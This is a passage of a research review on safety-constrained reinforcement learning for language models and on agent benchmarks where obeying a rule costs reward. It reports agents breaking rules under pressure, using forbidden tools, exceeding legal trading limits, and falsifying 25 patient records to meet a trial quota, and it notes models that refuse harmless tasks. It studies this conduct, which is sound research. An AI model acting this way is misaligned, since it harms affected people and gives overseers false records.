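The results don't show whether the remaining unsafe answers are of that kind. Dai and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both come close by plotting each response's helpfulness score against its harm score. But the plots don't include the helpfulness of the best safe answer to the same prompt, so a reader can't tell how much less reward that answer would have earned.

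### High-confidence limits and limits on the worst responses

A model's average harmfulness on a sample of prompts may, by chance, be lower than its true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses this with a method that first trains the model under a pessimistic version of the safety limit, then uses an upper confidence bound to test whether the trained model meets the actual limit. On three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the paper reports that the method produces safe models with high probability and improves harmlessness and helpfulness compared with earlier methods.

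A high-confidence safety test guards against sampling error. But if the test limits average harm, a model can pass with complete confidence while giving dangerous answers to one kind of prompt, as long as its other answers are very safe.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of harm scores. They require first-order stochastic dominance over a reference model, meaning that for every level of harm, the trained model exceeds that level no more often than the reference does. A model can't meet this condition by balancing a few terrible answers with many extremely safe ones, unless the reference model gave equally terrible answers at least as often. They also let the designer give more weight to the worst part of the distribution.

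Even so, the condition depends only on how often each level of harm occurs. If the distribution pools all prompts, two models with the same number of equally harmful answers are equally acceptable, even if one gives them at random and the other gives them wherever refusing would lose the most reward. Likewise, the vehicle that fails in every storm has the same distribution of failures as one that fails on a random tenth of its trips.

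*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, which uses CVaR to maximise the average reward of the lowest-reward fraction of responses. Whether this improves safety depends on what the reward measures. If it measured only helpfulness, refusals of dangerous requests would be among the lowest-scoring responses, and training would push the model to refuse less often.

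### When standardised scores change the price

Many recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. The usual version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which could greatly affect the rule that sets the penalty for violating a safety limit.

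*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, standardises reward and harm separately and combines them, weighting harm by a multiplier λ. Suppose the unsafe responses in a group earn ΔR more reward than the safe ones and do one unit more harm. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward gap equal to the harm gap, whatever ΔR was. If half the group is unsafe, for example, both gaps are 2. On every such prompt, the unsafe responses therefore score higher than the safe ones if λ is below 1 and lower if it is above 1.

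The size of the reward lost by acting safely would then not affect the result. Real rewards also vary for other reasons, so a large ΔR stands out more than a small one and some of the pattern should remain. Still, this form of training should concentrate violations less than the formula predicts. A study that used it and found no concentration would provide little evidence about methods that use raw scores.

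Standardising after combining the scores causes a different problem. Once harm dominates the differences within a group, doubling λ doubles both the differences and the standard deviation, so dividing one by the other cancels the change. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) identifies this problem in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Its method keeps λ in the final signal and corrects the harm scores using a few hundred labelled responses. Harm on unseen prompts was 4.8%, against 8.9% under standard GRPO, and was lower in every repeated training run. The largest gains were on attacks hidden in images and on a benchmark not used in training.

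### A clinical agent that refers too few patients

Agents that act over several steps are closer to the delivery robot, since each step changes what they can do later. *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a doctor's practice using 2,428 real patient records. The agent can question a simulated patient, examine them and order tests. It then either diagnoses and treats the patient or refers them to a specialist, which ends the case. The formal limits apply to average safety failures and average diagnostic costs. Safety failures include missed and unnecessary referrals.

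They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with ordinary GRPO and with a constrained version that adjusts λ.

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constrained version did best on diagnosis and had slightly fewer safety failures of both kinds than ordinary GRPO. But the difference in missed referrals was only three patients out of the 201 who needed one, too few to mean much. Chen and colleagues say the agent remains far from clinically acceptable safety.

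The missed referrals could be an example of deliberate violation. A referral ends the case before the agent can make a diagnosis, so the agent may lose the reward for a correct one. If this incentive causes the missed referrals, they should be most common among patients whose illness the agent can identify. In one case, the untrained model found a mass, diagnosed rectal cancer and treated it in the practice, while the trained agent referred the patient immediately.

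However, the reported results don't break down missed referrals by how much reward a referral would have given up. The starting model also missed most needed referrals, with odds of about 8.6 to 1, and constrained training reduced those odds to 4.6 to 1. Most of the remaining misses could therefore be old behaviour that training didn't correct.

Chen and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is dangerous because a large enough reward for accuracy can outweigh it. A large enough reward can also outweigh any finite value of the safety multiplier, λ. They capped λ at 6 to keep training stable, which makes it a fixed penalty once it reaches that value.

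### Agents with a spending limit

The clearest breakdown of violations comes from a study of resource budgets rather than safety, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on two small Qwen3.5 models to finish tasks within a stated budget of steps, tokens or calls to other software. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent handles everyday requests by writing code.

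They warn that if one limit covers all budgets together, an agent can exceed tight budgets and offset this by staying under generous ones. To avoid this, two of their methods learn a separate penalty for each budget. Peng and colleagues found the same offsetting between prompts.

One of these, called Rate, subtracts a penalty Λ from the return of any run that goes over budget. Before the penalty, a successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0. An agent about to exhaust its budget can stop and fail with a return of 0, or carry on with an expected return of p − Λ, where p is its chance of success. It does better to carry on whenever p is greater than Λ. Lamb and colleagues cap Λ at 1, so a success over budget never scores below a failure within it.

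Another method, Gate-Neg, gives a return of −1 to every run over budget, even if it succeeds. It generally produced the highest compliance, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 for a milder version that gives those runs zero. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty may make the agent hesitate near the limit. No method achieved perfect compliance across all budgets.

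They report compliance separately for each budget, which is useful because staying within a tight budget is likely to sacrifice the most success. On a set of personal-assistant tasks that the agents hadn't trained on, compliance rose with the size of the budget. The price rule predicts this, but an agent that always tries to comply would also overrun a tight budget more often, because it has less room for error. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the agents that went over budget could still have stopped in time.

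### Robots and agents that use tools

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. SafeVLA, one of the first projects to train them under a safety limit, treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SafeVLA lowered cumulative safety costs while maintaining task success, with some transfer to a real robot.

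*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this kind of training for leaving violations in place or making robots too cautious. It trains a separate model to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training then maximises reward where the robot can stay safe and focuses on recovery near unsafe states. Across five benchmarks, this reduced cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the task success rate by 0.13.

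If the estimate is accurate, reward can't outweigh safety near the boundary, so the robot has no incentive to violate the limit deliberately there. The improvement over SafeVLA fits that explanation, but cumulative cost counts all violations, so it would also fall if the robot only got better at avoiding accidents. SafeDojo has a further source of error because it trains inside a learned simulation and limits the safety cost that the simulation predicts.

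Work on software agents often combines safety and task success in one reward. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, train agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where tool calls do no real harm. They classify user requests and tool outputs as benign, malicious or sensitive, and shape the reward according to the category. They report that the agents resist attacks much better on several benchmarks and perform well on harmless tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) also uses a composite reward, scored over the whole episode, to train agents to decide when to check for danger and when to refuse.

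A composite reward has no explicit limit, but if it adds a safety score to a task score, the weight on safety acts as a fixed λ. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several newer methods that give agents more detailed feedback on each episode. One of them, FATE, compares training examples on security, usefulness, excessive refusal and validity without adding up the scores. This could avoid a fixed trade-off between these goals, at least when selecting examples.

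*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) combines limits on requests and delays with penalties for failure. Each limit is weighted separately. A web agent might therefore respect a tight limit on requests and still accept failures if avoiding them would take too many requests.

### What has been tested

Peng and colleagues found that a model can meet a safety limit on average while many of its answers are unsafe. A stronger claim is that the unsafe answers concentrate where answering safely would lose the most reward. The main results from Dai and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't test this, and the totals reported for the robot models couldn't show it. Lamb and colleagues come closest, but they studied spending limits, and their result has an obvious alternative explanation. No published study seems to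 have looked for the pattern and failed to find it, so the lack of positive results isn't evidence against it.

Any such test would have to rule out other reasons for unsafe answers, such as errors in the harm model. In Dai and colleagues' three rounds of training, the harm model's safety judgement matched the human label for 85% to 96% of test responses. The language model may learn to exploit the remaining errors, and would then give harmful answers without having made any trade-off. Such errors can't explain the unsafe answers in Peng and colleagues' table, because the same harm model was used for training and scoring, so those answers were harmful by the standard the language model was trained on.

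A consistent bias in the harm scores distorts λ, because the update to λ compares measured harm with the limit. If the harm model reads 3 percentage points too high and the limit is 2%, λ keeps rising even when there is no harm. If it reads too low, λ may fall to zero while the trained model is still breaking the limit. *Safety as a Budget* concludes that an uncorrected bias in the scorer determines how λ changes. Unsafe answers would then be too common or too rare overall, so a test should compare prompts within the same model.

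Training may also fail to bring a model within the safety limit. The stepwise method left Llama's average harm at 4.12, above the limit of zero, even though safe responses could offset harmful ones in that average. Llama's helpfulness rose by 2.90, the most of any model in the comparison. This could be a trade of safety for reward, but it is equally possible that the safety stage of training had too little effect.

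Because Safe RLHF's limit applies to an average, needlessly cautious answers to ordinary questions can make room for harmful answers elsewhere, so the same model may have both problems. Excessive refusal can also hide a link between unsafe answers and reward, because a model that refuses almost everything gives too few unsafe answers to sort by reward. In Chen and colleagues' tests of existing models, Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of needed referrals, one of the lowest figures, but it failed to manage 71.8% of the patients who didn't need a specialist.

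A proper test looks feasible because Dai and colleagues released their data and code, and the Alpaca model, the Safe RLHF version and both scoring models are public. A researcher could sample perhaps a hundred responses to each prompt before and after training, have an independent judge decide which are harmful, and use the reward model to calculate ΔR for each prompt. Running the same analysis on a model trained only for helpfulness and on one trained with RePO would show whether either kind of limit makes the line flatter.

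## Tests of language-model agents when the safe option costs more

Even without knowing how an agent was trained, researchers can test whether it trades safety for reward at a fixed rate. They give it a task in which obeying a safety rule makes success harder, and count how often it breaks the rule. If it does trade at a fixed rate, it should break the rule more often when obeying means giving up more reward. The cleanest test changes only the amount of reward given up and keeps the task and the harm the same. Few existing tests do this, because their designers mainly wanted to know whether agents break rules at all.

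### Changing the gain from a harmful choice

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the role of a manager with a goal, such as raising a farm's crop yield. The model chooses between an option that achieves the goal but harms people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and one that harms nobody but performs worse. The gain from the harmful option is either 10% or 50%, and the harm is either 5% or 15%.

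At 5% harm, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen3 models chose the harmful option more often when the gain was 50% than when it was 10%. At 50% gain, every model chose the harmful option less often when the harm rose to 15%. Both results fit the price rule.

The larger gain hardly changed how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved, but they already avoided harm in about 88% and 96% of cases, and an effect is harder to see when harmful choices are rare. If a larger gain multiplied the odds of a harmful choice by 1.5, a model that had chosen harm 50% of the time would choose it 60% of the time, but a model that had chosen it 4% of the time would choose it only 5.9% of the time.

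The benchmark has 1,428 scenarios with harm to people and 1,012 control scenarios in which the only harm is to cheap, replaceable objects. GPT-4o pursued the goal in 97% of the control scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 13%. Sonnet 4 may therefore avoid almost anything described as harmful, whatever the stakes. That would also make it look insensitive to how much the safe option sacrifices.

The test uses only two levels of gain, so it can show the direction of an effect but not its threshold or slope. The models pick an option but never carry it out. The scenarios also contain other incentives, such as a warning that the model may be shut down if it misses its goals.

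### Targets that rise during a run

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight language models as agents that use software tools, for example to trade shares or set wages. Across 828 cases, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A second part of the study is more relevant to the price rule. The agent works for 30 periods and remembers earlier ones, while its performance target keeps rising. In a matched control, the target stays the same. For example, an agent that sets wages might meet an early labour-cost target while paying the legal minimum, but have to pay less than that to meet a later one. Ling and colleagues report that some agents complied at first and began to break rules as the targets rose.

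The control is valuable because a long run alone might also make agents drift away from a rule. But a rising target makes the safe option fall further short and also signals to the agent that its employer wants more. A cleaner test would keep the target fixed and gradually make compliance more expensive, for instance by raising market wages.

The violation rate also leaves out decisions where the agent takes no action. If higher targets made cautious agents stop acting, the rate among the remaining actions could rise even if no agent had become more willing to break a rule. Ling and colleagues report inaction separately, so readers can check for this.

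In the separate cases, none of the eight models made a trade above a legal position limit when a user explicitly asked for one. When the agent only had a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two others did so in more than 30%. This difference is hard to explain with a single fixed penalty for violations, because the user's request should, if anything, make a violation more rewarding. Perhaps training to refuse harmful requests made the models treat a requested violation as much worse than one they chose themselves.

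### When the safe option can't succeed

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent two tools that supposedly achieve the same result. The safe one always returns an error, and the instructions warn against using the other. If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as closer deadlines or larger financial losses. Only the apparent consequences of failing the task change as the pressure increases.

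Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models on 979 scenarios covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes AI systems copying themselves or acquiring resources. They combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure. Averaged across the models, violations occurred in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure, because the agent has more chances to fail in the runs under pressure. The baseline has one stage of up to 12 turns, while a run under pressure has up to 13 such stages, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any stage counts as a violation. If the probability of a violation at each stage stays at its baseline value p, repetition alone can raise the probability of at least one violation to as much as 1 − (1 − p)¹³. The third column below gives this maximum for five of the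 models.

| Model | Violations without pressure | Maximum from repetition alone | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | over 99% | 79.0% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeds the maximum that repetition alone could add. Repetition would add less than this if some scenarios are much more tempting than others, so pressure probably affected other models too. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, for example, committed over 90% of their violations immediately after a pressure message. But any new message might prompt an agent to reconsider, so the study would need a control with 12 neutral reminders to isolate the effect of pressure.

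Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised o4-mini's violation rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still described the consequences. The safe option had no more drawbacks than before, so the new name must have changed how the model evaluated the harm.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave agents more realistic tasks on a sandboxed computer. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 are eligible because the other 25 have a lab result just above the cut-off. One model overwrote all 25 records and called this correcting data quality.

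Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs. The violation rates were 21.2% for GPT-5.5, 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.8% for Grok 4.20, the highest of the 12 models. Four language models scored the runs, and no human checked the scores.

Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the result and one that only makes clear how much depends on it. The honest option falls equally short of the result in both, so Li and colleagues varied how insistent the instructions were, not how much of the result the agent gives up by being honest. Of 473 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rules under both versions in 109, only under the demanding version in 50, and only under the softer version in 30.

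To test the price rule, it would be cleaner to keep the patients the same and vary the consequences of missing the quota, from a day's delay to cancellation of the trial, than to vary the number of eligible patients. With 49 eligible patients instead of 30, an honest agent would miss the quota by only one, but a dishonest agent would also need to falsify only one record instead of 20, so the harm would fall too.

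### A small fine can reduce compliance

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) kept the cost of the safe option fixed and varied the penalty instead. An agent recommends a supplier for printer cartridges under an environmental rule that requires certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charges $2,800, so complying costs $2,400 more.

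Some versions of the prompt also include a fine and the likelihood of an audit. Okamoto and colleagues calculated the expected fines by treating "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" as probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Fine | Audit | Expected fine | Choice that minimises expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| none mentioned | not mentioned | – | uncertified |
| $2,400 | unlikely | $480 | uncertified |
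| $4,800 | possible | $2,400 | either |
| $7,200 | likely | $5,760 | certified |

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. Its compliance fell to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Gemma 4's compliance fell from 100% to 48% with the small fine, while five of the 12 models complied every time with or without the small fine. Each condition had at most 25 trials, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the two large drops are too big to be.

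A fixed internal penalty for breaking the rule can't explain this. A stated fine would add to that penalty, just as a repair bill adds to λ for the vehicle in the storm, so even a small fine should never make a violation more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) finding that parents collected their children late more often after a daycare introduced a fine. On this reading, the fine turns a prohibition into a price that the agent may decide to pay. The models may instead have treated weak enforcement as a sign that the rule didn't matter much. In either case, the model's effective λ depends on the wording of the prompt.

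### Other explanations for the violations

The models usually seem to detect that they are breaking a rule. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, they identified the tool as forbidden in over 99% of cases. When Li and colleagues had models judge their own runs afterwards, seven of the 11 models with violations rated at least 82% of those runs unethical.

But an agent can know a rule and still be unsure whether it outranks the user's request. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built 97 workplace scenarios in which no agent can fully finish the task without breaking a rule. An agent that stops in time falls slightly short of the goal. They tested 12 open models, varying where the rule appeared and how strongly the software pushed the agent to continue.

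| Where the rule appears | Violations without a push to continue | Violations with a push to continue |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agent gives up the same amount by obeying in all four cases, so that loss can't explain these differences. The agents hadn't missed the rule either, since in 98.3% of the document-rule violations with a push to continue, it had appeared on screen before the agent first used a work tool. The models seem to give much less weight to rules in documents than to rules from the user.

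Some instructions also nearly authorise the violation. When Simhi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that only its goal mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56% to under 1%. This shows how fragile its safety training is, but an agent that simply follows instructions would do the same without weighing any trade-offs.

Training that rewards only task completion is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a model trained with no safety limit would also break rules more often as the safe option became more burdensome. Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of their training didn't predict which models complied. Li and colleagues explicitly decline to make causal claims about training. In their tests, the violation rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, but this could reflect weaker safety training,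 stronger rewards for finishing tasks or something else.

The agent may also be playing a role. Two of Li and colleagues' scenarios involve almost the same statistical task, but models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The models might be imitating likely human behavior in each situation, or treating fraud in a grant application as more serious.

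Simhi and colleagues also found responses in which the model seemed to recognise a test. Such a model might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the victims as fictional and choose the harmful option more readily. If recognition were equally common however much had to be given up for the safe option, it would change the overall violation rate without explaining why violations rise as the sacrifice grows. But extreme stakes may make a test easier to recognise, so researchers would need to measure recognition at each level of sacrifice.

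It's unclear whether more reasoning makes agents safer. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, report that when an agent can't finish its task within the rules, advanced reasoning speeds up the decline in safety because models construct justifications for breaking them. But in *ManagerBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided harm more often with unlimited reasoning (56%) than with very little (34%). Part of that gap may come from formatting, since the model often didn't give its answer in the required form when its reasoning was restricted, and Simhi and colleagues counted a missing answer as a failure. GPT-5 behaved almost the same at both reasoning settings.

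There is little evidence from real use. Lee and colleagues cite a recent incident in which agents trained to be persistent rarely abandoned their tasks and increasingly used out-of-bounds methods on tasks they couldn't solve. The price rule would predict this if giving up meant losing a large reward, but training that rewarded only completion would also lead to it.

### An experiment to identify the cause

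Researchers would have to control the training as well as the test to find out whether a safety limit causes the pattern. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) partly does this by training agents for safety and helpfulness in sequence. Training that made agents safer tended to make them less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. But this trade-off across differently trained agents doesn't show how any one agent responds when choosing the safe option means giving up more.

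A more direct experiment would train three groups of agents from the same starting model, with the same tasks and amount of training. One group would train with no limit, one with a limit on average violations and one with a whole-run limit.

Each run must offer several chances to break the rule, because with only one, the average number of violations would equal the share of unsafe runs and the two limits would be identical. For example, the agent could process ten payments, some of which lack a required second signature. It can wait for the signature, which loses points, or pay immediately. The researchers set this penalty and tell the agent what it is, and a program checks the payment log for violations.

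The two limits should be equally strict in practice, so the researchers could adjust the thresholds until both groups have violations in, say, 10% of runs during training. The training tasks should cover the full range of losses from waiting and use raw scores, because standardising the scores within each group of responses can hide how large the loss is. After training, the researchers would freeze the agents and vary the loss from waiting on new tasks.

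The softened price rule predicts that all three groups will violate the limit more often as waiting becomes more expensive. The table shows this for a single payment, with the numbers from the earlier example: the starting model pays early 10% of the time, β is 0.5, and the limit adds a penalty of 1.5 units.

| Reward lost by waiting | Early payments, no limit | Early payments, with a limit |
|---|---|---|
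| 0 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 45% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |

Each extra unit multiplies the odds of early payment by 7.4 both with and without the limit, so the limit did not make the agent more sensitive to cost. The researchers should compare odds, because percentage-point changes could suggest otherwise. Between 2 and 3 units, the rate rises by 46 percentage points with the limit and by only 12 without it.

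If the odds of a violation rise equally fast with cost in all three groups, the limits make violations rarer but don't change the agents' sensitivity to cost. If the odds rise faster in the groups with limits, the limits increase this sensitivity. If the odds barely rise in those groups but rise sharply in the group without a limit, the agents with limits have probably learned to treat the rule as fixed, which would contradict the price rule.

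After the first violation, only the average limit still penalises further early payments, so the two limits should lead to different behaviour. An agent trained under the whole-run limit should behave from that point like one trained without a limit. The transcript shows the agent its earlier actions, so it needs no separate memory bit to record a violation.

Comparing runs that contain a violation would be misleading, because agents probably commit their first violation mostly in runs where the cost of waiting is high. It would be better to start all three groups from the same transcript, in which one unsigned payment has already gone out, and then vary the cost of waiting for the next signature. Some training runs should also start this way, so that the situation isn't new to the agents.

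The experiment also needs a version without the signature rule, similar to the control that Lee and colleagues used, to check that agents which don't pay early are obeying the rule and not just failing at the task. In another version, waiting should lose the agent no points, so that a trade-off can't explain any violations. The researchers should keep the rule's wording and position the same throughout and change only the number of points.

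Each group should include several separately trained agents, because two training runs with the same settings can produce different behaviour. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in violations from 10% to 15%, a test needs about 700 independent runs at each of the two costs. Li and colleagues had at most 40 runs per model for each wording, so a test like theirs could easily miss an effect of this size.
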